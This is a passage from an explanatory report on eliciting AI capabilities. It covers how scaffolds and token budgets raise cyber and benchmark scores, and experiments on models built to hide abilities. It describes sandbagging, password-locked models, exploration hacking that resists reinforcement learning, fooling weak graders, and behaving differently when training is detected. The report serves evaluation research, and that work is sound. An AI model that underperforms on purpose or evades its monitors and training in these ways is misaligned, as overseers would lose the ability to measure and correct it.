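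A scaffold can also change which of a developer's own benchmarks a model meets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which the model speeds up a kernel, low-level code that does the heavy arithmetic in AI systems. The model's best speedup was 190-fold in Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427-fold in an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup would take a human about 8 hours and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. The model therefore fell just short of the 8-hour mark in the standard scaffold but far exceeded the 40-hour mark in the experimental one.

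Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools were limiting performance more than the model itself was. Both speedups exceeded the test's formal threshold of 100-fold, so the result did not change the outcome of this test. But it weakened Anthropic's broader conclusion that the model could not replace an entry-level AI researcher, which the company called more tenuous than any earlier conclusion of this kind. These are the best results from repeated runs, so they show what the model can achieve rather than its typical performance.

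### How a scaffold raises a score

#### Tools

Tools let a model do things it otherwise does badly or cannot do at all. With a Python interpreter, it can calculate exactly instead of estimating, and with a debugger, it can check what a program did and fix an attempt that almost worked. Even a simple tool can have a large effect. On FigQA, a test of reading figures from biology papers, Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% without tools and 78.3% when Anthropic let it crop images to look at details. Human experts scored 77%, so the model was well below them without the cropping tool and slightly above them with it.

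A missing tool can also hide an ability. ARTEMIS worked through text commands and could not operate graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that required a graphical interface, but ARTEMIS missed it until Lin and colleagues gave it hints. Working through text was an advantage on another machine, where the professionals gave up when their browsers refused to load an outdated page, but both versions of ARTEMIS reached it.

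#### Memory and context compaction

To keep a long task within the context window, scaffolds replace the earlier history with a summary, which is called compaction, and keep notes that the model can consult later. ARTEMIS keeps a task list and divides its work into sessions. At the end of each session, it summarises its progress, clears the context and resumes from the summary. It ran for 16 hours, but Lin and colleagues counted only the first ten to match the professionals. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent in just under two hours. Part of ARTEMIS's advantage may therefore come from working longer.

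Without such a mechanism, extra time may achieve little. Wei and colleagues found that their agent often repeated the same command without making progress, and that the context window became a limit as they allowed more steps. Compaction also helps only if the model can use it. Anthropic used compaction to let models work far beyond their context windows on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 improved with a larger token budget, but the older Sonnet 4.5 did not.

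#### Division of work among agents

A scaffold can run several copies of a model at once, each with its own instructions and context. In ARTEMIS, a supervisor hands tasks to sub-agents and writes a specialised prompt for each. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once. When a scan turns up something interesting, the supervisor can send a sub-agent to investigate while the rest of the search continues. One of the professionals, by contrast, noted a vulnerable server but never went back to it.

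Using a coordinating agent with sub-agents helps most when a task has many separate leads, as tasks involving a large network do. On BrowseComp, Anthropic reached 86.8% with this setup, only 2.8 points more than with its best single agent. The gain on a second search test was between one and two points.

#### Checking and retrying

A scaffold that can check whether an answer is right can discard failures and try again. This method suits many security tasks, because an attack usually either works or fails. Naptime tested each proposed answer by running it, and Glazunov and Brand found that separate attempts explored different ideas better than one long attempt. Wei and colleagues had the model add advice to its own prompt after each failure, which worked better than plain repetition and took only one extra step per attempt.

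Retrying is less useful against a live system, where failed attempts have consequences. There, an attacker must improve the agent beforehand, on practice tasks.

Checking also matters within a single attempt. In runs on the harder GAIA questions where a tool had returned an error, Starace found that the models still answered correctly 57% of the time with the planner-actor-rater scaffold, 51% with planner-then-executor and 38% with ReAct. The rater may have helped by detecting mistakes and sending the work back, but the study did not test this. ARTEMIS has a similar checking stage, which filters out findings it cannot reproduce. Even so, only 55% of the flaws that ARTEMIS reported with GPT-5 were valid, while most of the professionals made no false reports.

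#### Fit between scaffold and model

A scaffold that raises one model's score can lower another's. On the easier GAIA questions, the planner-then-executor scaffold gave Gemini and GPT-5.5 their best scores, but it cut Haiku's from 46% to 23%. On the harder questions, the planner-actor-rater scaffold clearly beat ReAct for all three Claude models once Starace left out the faulty runs, but it did not for Gemini or GPT-5.5. A tester who reuses one model's best scaffold on another may therefore underestimate the second model.

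Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect scores. The smaller models did poorly in Naptime partly because the prompt did not mention that the task involved exploiting a flaw. Adding one sentence that said so raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. Prompts and scaffolds also affect whether a model refuses. Claude Sonnet 4 refused the network task in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but Lin and colleagues saw no refusals from the same model in ARTEMIS.

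### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

If scaffolds mainly make up for a model's weaknesses, their effect should shrink as models improve, and poor elicitation would become less of a problem. There is some evidence for this. On the easier GAIA questions, excluding faulty runs, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. Davidson and colleagues found that asking a model to reason step by step helped newer models less than older ones. Developers can also train a model to plan and check its own work without a scaffold.

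But the pattern disappears on the harder GAIA questions, where the gaps for the same three models were 26, 22 and 28 points, and the strongest model had the largest gap. The difference in tools also affects these figures. Stronger models can also make better use of the same tool. The image-cropping tool raised Opus 4.5's FigQA score by about 13 points and raised the score of its successor, Opus 4.6, by about 20. In Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo gained far more than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not reliably carry out all the steps the tools required.

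These results are consistent with each other if the effect of scaffolding depends on how hard the task is for the model. When a task is easy, the model succeeds in any reasonable scaffold. When the model is too weak to operate the scaffold, a more elaborate one does not help and may make performance worse. Scaffolding matters most for tasks that are just within the model's reach. As models improve, scaffolding would then still matter, but for harder tasks. Rule-outs depend on those harder tasks, because developers use the hardest tests they have to show that a model still falls short of a threshold.

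Some scaffolds lower scores by losing information. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six models with and without scaffolds in 60,112 scored evaluations. The tests covered bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. These tests measure safety behaviour, not dangerous capability, so the results do not show how far a scaffold could raise a model's ability to cause harm. Two of the three scaffolds, ReAct and a multi-agent design, changed the average score by less than one point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points.

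Map-reduce splits a question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. When it split multiple-choice questions, it usually dropped the answer options, so most copies were answering an open-ended question instead. A capability test would understate a model's ability in the same way if its scaffold dropped part of the task.

The averages also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. Gringras concludes that developers need to test safety in each configuration they use. Because the scores moved in opposite directions, testers also cannot correct for a scaffold by adjusting every model's score by the same number of points, at least for this kind of behaviour.

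### The best scaffold may not exist yet

A comparison of scaffolds can show only the best result among the scaffolds tested. If three scaffolds give similar scores, they may have reached the model's limit, or they may all lack the same tool. The gap between the best and worst scaffold in a study is therefore a minimum estimate of how much of the model's capability the worst one missed.

Hints provide some evidence of ability that no existing scaffold brings out. Lin and colleagues chose four flaws that the professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail. It found each flaw with at least one level of hint. This suggests that it could carry out the attacks but had trouble recognising where to look, so a scaffold that directed its attention better might raise its score. The result does not show that anyone could build such a scaffold without already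 knowing the answers.

Developers can also ask experts to forecast what better scaffolds would achieve. Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. The company then contacted the five in the last two groups. It reported that they had either used a different or easier standard or become more pessimistic on reflection, and that none of the 16 believed the model could be made into such a replacement. Checking those five answers was reasonable, but unless the company checked the other eleven as carefully, it could correct only mistakes that overestimated the model.

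Davidson and colleagues suggest allowing for future improvements with a safety buffer, by introducing protections at a lower level of ability than the one considered dangerous. It is hard to decide how large the buffer should be. Moving GPT-5 from CyAgent to ARTEMIS added less than three percentage points on Cybench but nearly tripled its score on the live network, so a buffer based on the Cybench result would have been far too small.

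## Controlled comparisons: the same model with more computation

Testers can also keep the model and its scaffold fixed and change only how much computation the model may use on a task. Most agent tests cap this, usually with a token budget, to control costs and keep results comparable. The cap doesn't affect the result if a model that fails with 2 million tokens would also fail with 50 million. This was often true until late 2025, because models lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from mistakes and soon stopped making progress. In 2026, two studies by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that this was no longer true for many tasks.

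### Cyber tasks with 50 million tokens

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests by AISI and Irregular on models released before and during November 2025. Each organisation used part of its private test sets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one pass through the agent's loop. Both used compaction to keep long runs going.

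Success rates kept rising as the budget grew, and they rose more for the newer models. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget went from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as unsolved. The long runs were cheap. AISI's cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, while a few of Irregular's hardest challenges cost close to $100 a run. Testers pay much more in total because they need many tasks and several attempts at each, but an attacker with one target avoids that expense.

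In AISI's results, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. To show what this could mean for a safety decision, AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5 points. The same model would score about 17% with 10 million tokens, and would need about 2.4 billion to reach 60%. The trend cannot continue indefinitely, because success cannot exceed 100% and a model may stop improving long before that.

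The samples were large enough to show that bigger budgets help but too small to estimate success rates precisely. AISI also could not say how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold, which has to keep a very long run going. But new models gained more than old ones in the same type of scaffold, so at least part of the gain came from the models.

### Other kinds of task

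In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the comparison to software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and medicine. In the technical paper behind it, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks in one simple scaffold, and added AISI's existing cyber results for a partly different set of models. On the public benchmarks, a model could submit an answer, revise it and submit again until it ran out of tokens or began repeating itself. In half the runs, the model was told whether each answer was correct.

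AISI presents the results as capability curves, which plot the score against tokens used. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's capability. Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Much of that gain, however, comes at budgets that some published evaluations already allow. McFadyen and colleagues estimated the typical budget for each benchmark and measured how much the models gained beyond it.

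| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
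| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gain on TerminalBench is partly due to a small increase in budget, and all six models were still improving when the test ended. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the budget produced almost no gain. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

The plateau was clearest on HealthBench, where every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens and hundreds of times as many made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra computation raised scores by 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were right and by 8.3 when they did not. Neither study tested biological or chemical weapons capability. Many tests of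 that capability use written questions, and extra computation helped on only one of the two written-question benchmarks here, so the cyber results cannot be used to decide how much computation to allow in biology tests.

AISI made these curves by running long attempts and recording how many tokens each had used when it first succeeded, rather than running each model separately at every budget. In a review of ways to measure agents' ability, METR (2026) points out that this matches a set of separate runs only if the agent takes no account of how much budget it has left. A model that knew it had only 2 million tokens might plan differently and do better than the low end of the curve suggests.

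### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

Tasks that take people longer usually take agents more tokens. AISI compared human time with token use on 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, taking the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each. Token use rose roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. (AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's, but these rise much faster than its fitted curve.) The scatter around the trend is wide, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) similarly reports that, for mathematical puzzles models already solve fairly reliably, the tokens used per correct answer mostly grew less than proportionally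 with human time.

Under a fixed token cap, a model gets a full attempt at short tasks but runs out of tokens on long ones. AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. The average number of steps it completed was still rising at that limit. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run on a newer and harder network, with safeguards off and no human defenders. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. A cap of 50 million tokens would have ended at least half of those runs before they succeeded.

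Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this effect from the higher token use that comes with larger tasks. A larger task would also cost more if a person did it. When an agent uses more tokens on the same task, its cost rises as a share of what a person would charge. Only this second kind of increase has a natural economic limit, which is reached when the agent costs as much as the person. A $10 run on a task that would take an expert a full day is far below that limit, so a tester who stops there stops well before cost would deter an attacker.

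The cap also distorts estimates of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, at which the model succeeds with a stated probability (AISI uses 80%). For the most capable models in the July study, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. For one other recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

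These effects are large, but if the token cap were the only limit, a budget 20 times as large would let the models finish tasks at least 20 times as long. The horizons rose only six- or sevenfold, so the models must be failing many long tasks for other reasons, and more tokens would not let them finish all of these tasks.

The 14-hour figure is also an extrapolation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the longest task in the set takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. Most of the human times are experts' estimates, not measurements. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt even when capped at 2.5 million tokens, so AISI cannot tell from this set at what task length the model's success starts to fall. This is one reason AISI kept the small cap for tracking progress. Without it, models succeeded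 so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon with the method it used in May.

For models released over the year before the July study, the fitted trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A government that tracks only the trend from capped tests would therefore underestimate how quickly models are improving for an attacker with a larger token budget.

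Other groups' results differ by field. When Lyptus Research raised the budget for GPT-5.3 Codex from 2 million to 10 million tokens, the model's time horizon on cyber tasks, measured at 50% success, increased from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder. But when METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 four times its usual budget on software tasks in February 2026, the horizon barely changed. METR's usual budget was 8 million tokens, which may already have been enough for most of its tasks. AISI itself cites METR's work as a reason to doubt that the cyber result extends to all software engineering.

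### One long attempt or many short ones

A budget of 50 million tokens allows one long attempt or 25 short attempts of 2 million each. In AISI's hypothetical, the long attempt succeeds 30% of the time. If each short attempt has an independent 5% chance on every task, 25 of them give a 72% chance of at least one success, so the short attempts are much better. But if the 5% is an average because short attempts always solve one task in 20 and never solve the rest, 25 of them still solve only 5% of the tasks, and the long attempt is better.

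McFadyen and colleagues tested this by splitting the same total budget into ten parts and counting a task as solved if any part succeeded. This raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where scores had stopped rising with longer runs. On the software and mathematics benchmarks, splitting added only three to six points, and only when the total budget was close to the largest tested. An agent that has to explore a codebase or a network loses that work each time it restarts.

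These gains also depend on identifying the successful attempt. That is much harder for medical advice or a laboratory protocol than for an exploit, because a novice with ten different answers may not know which to trust.

An agent can do best when its tokens are divided among a few sessions rather than used in one long session or many short ones. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents up to 100 million tokens on open-ended problems where solutions can keep improving, such as packing shapes into a small space. At first the agents improved faster than they would have by starting afresh each time, but later they improved more slowly. On the packing problem, three sessions sharing the 100 million tokens produced better solutions than either one long session or ten short ones. By the paper's ratings, the three-session result would beat the single session's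 about 82% of the time and the ten sessions' about 89% of the time. A tester who tries only one way of dividing the tokens can therefore underestimate what an agent can do with them.

### Why newer models gain more

McFadyen and colleagues broke newer models' progress into three parts to find out what the models do with extra tokens. Reach is the share of tasks that a model can solve in at least two separate attempts. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs to do so. Reach improved on all six benchmarks they analysed, reliability on all but HealthBench, and efficiency on only four. On the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, reach and reliability improved most for the hardest tasks.

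This explains why a small budget hides more of a newer model's ability. Stopping a test early doesn't change the score of an older model that cannot solve a hard task, but it lowers the score of a newer one that would have solved it after 30 million tokens. Comparing a new model with one that testers have already evaluated is also a risky shortcut, because two models can perform similarly at a small budget and very differently at a large one.

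The pattern has exceptions. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test set. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, an AI safety research institute, reports that the largest useful budget has grown over time but the gain per token shows no consistent trend. It also finds a plateau for models from every period. The disagreement comes partly from the choice of tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that the curves got clearly steeper with newer models on the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but hardly at all on the other three benchmarks.

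### Cost per success

Since the score depends on the budget, a tester needs a way to decide how much to spend. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In one challenge, involving a misused cryptographic scheme, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average cost of $3.81 per run. Even at that low rate, the expected cost was $224 per success, which many criminals could afford. In a harder challenge, a 4.16% success rate at $40.18 per run came to $965 per success. The successful runs in that challenge cost only $7.15 on average, because a run stops when it reaches the goal, while a failing run continues to the limit.

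The limit therefore affects the cost per success. If it is too low, almost no runs succeed, so each success is expensive. If it is too high, the tester pays for long runs in which the model made a fatal mistake early on. The cost per success is lowest somewhere in between, and AISI suggests using that minimum to choose a budget. The table illustrates this for one hard task with invented success rates, assuming every run uses its full budget at $1 per 5 million tokens.

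| Token budget | Cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $1 | 1% | $100 |
| 20 million | $4 | 20% | $20 |
| 50 million | $10 | 30% | $33 |
| 100 million | $20 | 33% | $61 |

The minimum here is at 20 million tokens, and an attacker who can retry freely would choose that budget. But the success rate keeps rising beyond it, so an attacker who has only one chance, because a failure would alert the defenders, would choose a longer run. An average over many tasks can also have its minimum at a budget where the hardest tasks are still unsolved. To rule out a capability, the tester also needs to know whether a larger budget would let the model solve new tasks, and AISI is working on a way to check this.

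Costs also vary, because a skilled attacker may have a cheaper agent than the tester and token prices keep falling. Irregular therefore recommends reporting token counts alongside dollar costs.

If a model never succeeds, the cost per success is undefined, and the useful figure is the amount the tester spent before giving up. Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one that the tester abandoned after $2. If the money paid for many independent runs, the earlier 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the expected cost per success is at least about a third of the total spent. For the $10,000 task, an attacker using the same method should therefore expect to pay more than about $3,300.

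## Experiments on models made to hide what they can do

Researchers build a model whose ability they know, make it hide that ability, and see whether testers can recover it. They call it a model organism, after the animals that biologists use to study disease. These experiments avoid two problems with comparing scaffolds and budgets on ordinary models. Nobody knows an ordinary model's real ability, so the comparisons cannot show how far the best method falls short of it, and researchers have to assume that the model is not holding back. A model organism can serve as the positive control that Kaur found missing from most accounts of red-teaming.

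A natural measure of success is the share of the hidden ability that returns:

recovery = (score after elicitation − score while hiding) / (open score − score while hiding)

If a model scores 70% openly, 30% while hiding its ability and 60% after elicitation, then elicitation has recovered 30 of the 40 hidden percentage points, or 75%. Dividing the final score by the open score would give 86%, so recovery figures from different studies are not always comparable.

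### Instructed and password-locked models

The easiest way to make a model hide an ability is to tell it to. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues did this on tests of hazardous knowledge. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper on how researchers study AI scheming, the prompt told the model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model then failed questions that it answered readily under control instructions. Because the instruction applies only to dangerous questions, the model's other scores can still look normal. A developer could do the same to get a dangerous model past a regulator, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' high emissions.

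A regulator who can change the prompt can remove the instruction. Hiding an ability in the weights is harder to undo. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to show their full ability only when the prompt contains a password. For programming, they did it as follows:

1. They fine-tuned a coding model with 7 billion parameters on solutions by GPT-4, which gave them a strong model.
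2. They trained a much weaker model, with 1 billion parameters, to imitate the strong one, so that it made real but poor attempts.
3. They trained the original 7-billion-parameter model on a mixture of the two. It learned to give strong answers to prompts with the password and weak answers to prompts without it.
4. They then tried to restore its full performance by further training, without using the password.

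The researchers repeated this for mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on one branch of mathematics also unlocked the others, even when each had its own password.

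The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's level but often left them far below their full ability, however many answers the testers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens one of Anthropic's 2024 safety evaluations, in which Anthropic tried to bring out Claude 3's weapons and cyber capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

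In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting with several kinds of training as ways to draw out the hidden abilities of password-locked models. Fine-tuning was generally the most effective, according to a summary in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026). Hofstätter and colleagues also built a tougher lock using circuit breaking, which retrains the model so that its internal activity moves far from its original pattern whenever the password is missing.

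### Why a few correct answers can restore an ability

A single solved problem cannot teach a model to program. The likely reason that it works on a locked model is that the model never lost the ability:

1. Locking leaves the machinery for good answers in place, because the model still needs it when the password appears. What locking adds is a switch that selects poor answers when the password is absent.
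2. Fine-tuning shows the model a prompt without the password, followed by a correct solution, and adjusts the weights to make each word of that solution more likely.
3. Turning off the switch takes a much smaller adjustment than learning the skill from nothing, so training tends to find it first.
4. The same switch controls the answers to other problems, so they improve too.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, found direct evidence of such a switch. They used prompts or training to make three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters fail easy science questions. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which adds to a running set of numbers. Tan and colleagues compared these numbers when a model was answering honestly and when it was hiding its ability, and found the direction in which they differed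 on average. They then reset the model's position along that direction, at a single layer, to its value during honest answers, without changing the weights. This restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%.

The edit had to come late enough in the network that later layers didn't restore the signal to sandbag, but before the model's answer was fixed.

This edit failed at every layer on the circuit-broken lock, because that lock changes the model's whole internal state across many layers at once. Tan and colleagues opened it by replaying the internal activity that a password produces. But in their main experiments, both methods relied on already having a way to make the model answer honestly, which an auditor would not normally have.

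Greenblatt and colleagues also found that a lock is harder to remove when it is part of a model's original training. In a toy task, small models that had learned to hide their ability from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that were locked later. Even so, a small amount of data eventually unlocked all of them.

### The auditing games

The testers in these experiments knew that the model was hiding something, but in a real evaluation they would not, so they might want to detect sandbagging as well as remove it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested detection through a contest in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. To win, the blue team had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagger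 and at 50% or less for every honest model.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had 80 more and could also train the models.

| Model | What the red team had made | Blue team's estimate, phase 1 | Blue team's estimate, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tests | 25% | 96% |
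| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but switches languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second, which is worse than guessing. After the first phase, it even named Cedar as the only model fit for deployment. The rules rewarded confidence, so the team's estimates were probably more extreme than its real beliefs, but they still favored the wrong answer for most of the models.

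Cedar was hard to catch because its mistakes were realistic. The red team had trained this 70-billion-parameter model to reproduce the output of an 8-billion-parameter one, so it failed the way a weak model does. In an earlier trial round, one of the sandbaggers, trained on examples written under instructions to do badly, sometimes made obviously deliberate errors, and the blue team caught it.

The blue team also found honest models suspicious. Yew repeated commands that had already failed, which is ordinary behaviour for a small model, but the team expected better because Yew seemed large. Some prompts raised the scores of honest models as much as those of sandbaggers, even prompts unrelated to the task, such as Bible verses. A deception probe, which looks for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, did single out Cedar, but it also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the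 team did not trust it enough to act on it.

The blue team changed its verdict on Cedar after fine-tuning it on one correct answer, written by a stronger model, which sharply raised its scores on many tests. The team ran out of time to do the same for the hacking puzzles. It trained Oak only on other tasks, saw no improvement in hacking, and wrongly lowered its estimate. After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one solved puzzle, and its score on the puzzles rose by about 35 points.

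The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the training must have done more than undo the sandbagging. Training also improved honest models, with Baobab gaining 10 points on a set of hard science questions. A tester can use the higher score to judge how capable a model could be, but can't tell whether the model was sandbagging, because the gain may mix recovered ability with ordinary improvement. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect.

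The blue team also trained the models to comply with harmful requests, which is roughly how a developer makes a helpful-only model. The models almost stopped refusing, but the hidden performance did not return and most scores fell. *The Elicitation Game* and other earlier work had recovered abilities this way, often with training data much closer to the tests. If a helpful-only model scores low, refusal is therefore an unlikely cause, but the model may still be sandbagging.

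The red team had trained its models directly to sandbag, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that had to decide for itself when and how to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when the company pushed it to evade monitoring.

### Adding noise to the weights

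A tester who has no correct answers to train on can instead add small random numbers to the model's weights and rerun the test at several noise levels. Noise should lower the score of a model that isn't sandbagging, because it disrupts the computations that produce the answers. In a sandbagging model, it also disrupts whatever suppresses the ability. If the suppression fails first, the score rises before it falls, so a higher score after adding noise is a warning sign of sandbagging.

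Testers can express this as an improvement ratio, which is the best accuracy at any noise level divided by the accuracy without noise. Taylor and colleagues found ratios of about 2 for models that had only been told to sandbag. For Cedar and Oak, the ratio averaged only 1.09 on tasks where they sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they did not. The difference was statistically significant but too inconsistent to identify a sandbagger. Scores often rose a little even with the password in the prompt. Some of this may be chance, since the ratio uses the best result from many noisy runs and so tends to exceed 1 even if noise doesn't help.

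Jang and colleagues got a clearer signal from a model with 14 billion parameters, which they had trained to write faulty code in response to signs of a safety test. Moderate noise improved the model's code when those signs were present, though stronger noise ruined it. Without the signs, its accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased.

A marked rise is therefore a reason to investigate, but the lack of one does not rule out hidden capabilities. The method also takes a lot of computation for long agent tasks, because the tester has to repeat each task at many noise levels and with different random numbers.

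### Why reinforcement learning can fail

For the hardest tasks, testers may be unable to write a correct solution but still able to recognise one, for instance by running an exploit to see if it works. Reinforcement learning needs only this second ability. In a common version, called GRPO, each round of training works like this:

1. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem.
2. A grader scores each attempt.
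3. Training makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely in future, and those below it less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on an attempt's advantage, which is the difference between its score and the group's average, divided by the spread of scores in the group. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the round, so training can reinforce a correct answer only after the model has produced one.

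Suppose each group has eight attempts. If a model answers correctly 5% of the time, 34% of groups will contain at least one success (1 − 0.95^8), which is plenty to learn from. If it answers correctly 0.1% of the time, fewer than one group in a hundred will contain a success, and at one in 100,000, only about one group in 12,500 will. So a model can resist this kind of training even if it sometimes reveals its ability, as long as its successes are rare enough.

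Greenblatt and colleagues saw this happen by accident. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming, where the locked model's weak answers were sometimes right. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a small model so bad at mathematics that it rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce.

Jang and colleagues built models to resist reinforcement learning. They call this resistance exploration hacking, because the model avoids exploring the answers that training would reward. Their coding model normally passed about 65% of test cases, but only about 20% when its input contained signs of a safety test. Reinforcement learning restored much of the hidden performance in a version lightly trained to resist, but the score of a more thoroughly trained version stayed flat. On a test of biological knowledge with a search tool, a similar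 model became less accurate during reinforcement learning, even though it rewarded accuracy.

Supervised training restored the ability in both cases. This method does not depend on the model's own attempts, because the tester supplies the correct answers. Jang and colleagues trained the coding model on quality-filtered examples from a model less than a third of its size, and it recovered within about 100 training steps.

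### Training with weak supervisors

Good examples may not exist for a model that is more capable than the people and models checking it. In 2026, Ryd and colleagues, from the MATS research programme, Redwood Research, the University of Oxford and Anthropic, tested whether poor examples would work instead. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes the design. A red team trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to give plausible wrong answers when instructed to, and it did so up to 90% of the time. A blue team tried to restore its performance on olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming contests.

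The blue team had ten verified answers and a weaker model as a supervisor, either GPT-4o-mini or the still weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The red team knew the blue team's methods and could prepare its model to withstand them.

| Blue team's method | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| Supervised training on Llama 3.1 8B's answers | as little as 40%, in mathematics |
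| Supervised training on the ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | almost always failed |
| Supervised training on a supervisor's answers, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% |

Reinforcement learning alone failed in two ways. When the weak supervisor did the grading, the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the supervisor, so the reward rose but accuracy did not. When the blue team used only the ten verified answers, the model never produced a correct answer. Supervised training beforehand, even on mediocre answers, led the model to produce some correct answers, which reinforcement learning could then make more common.

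The combined method depends on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. A model that can tell them apart may answer correctly throughout training, leaving nothing to correct, and then go back to sandbagging. When the red team gave its model clues about which phase it was in, recovery with the weaker supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. Keeping models from telling the difference may be hard in practice, because newer ones increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

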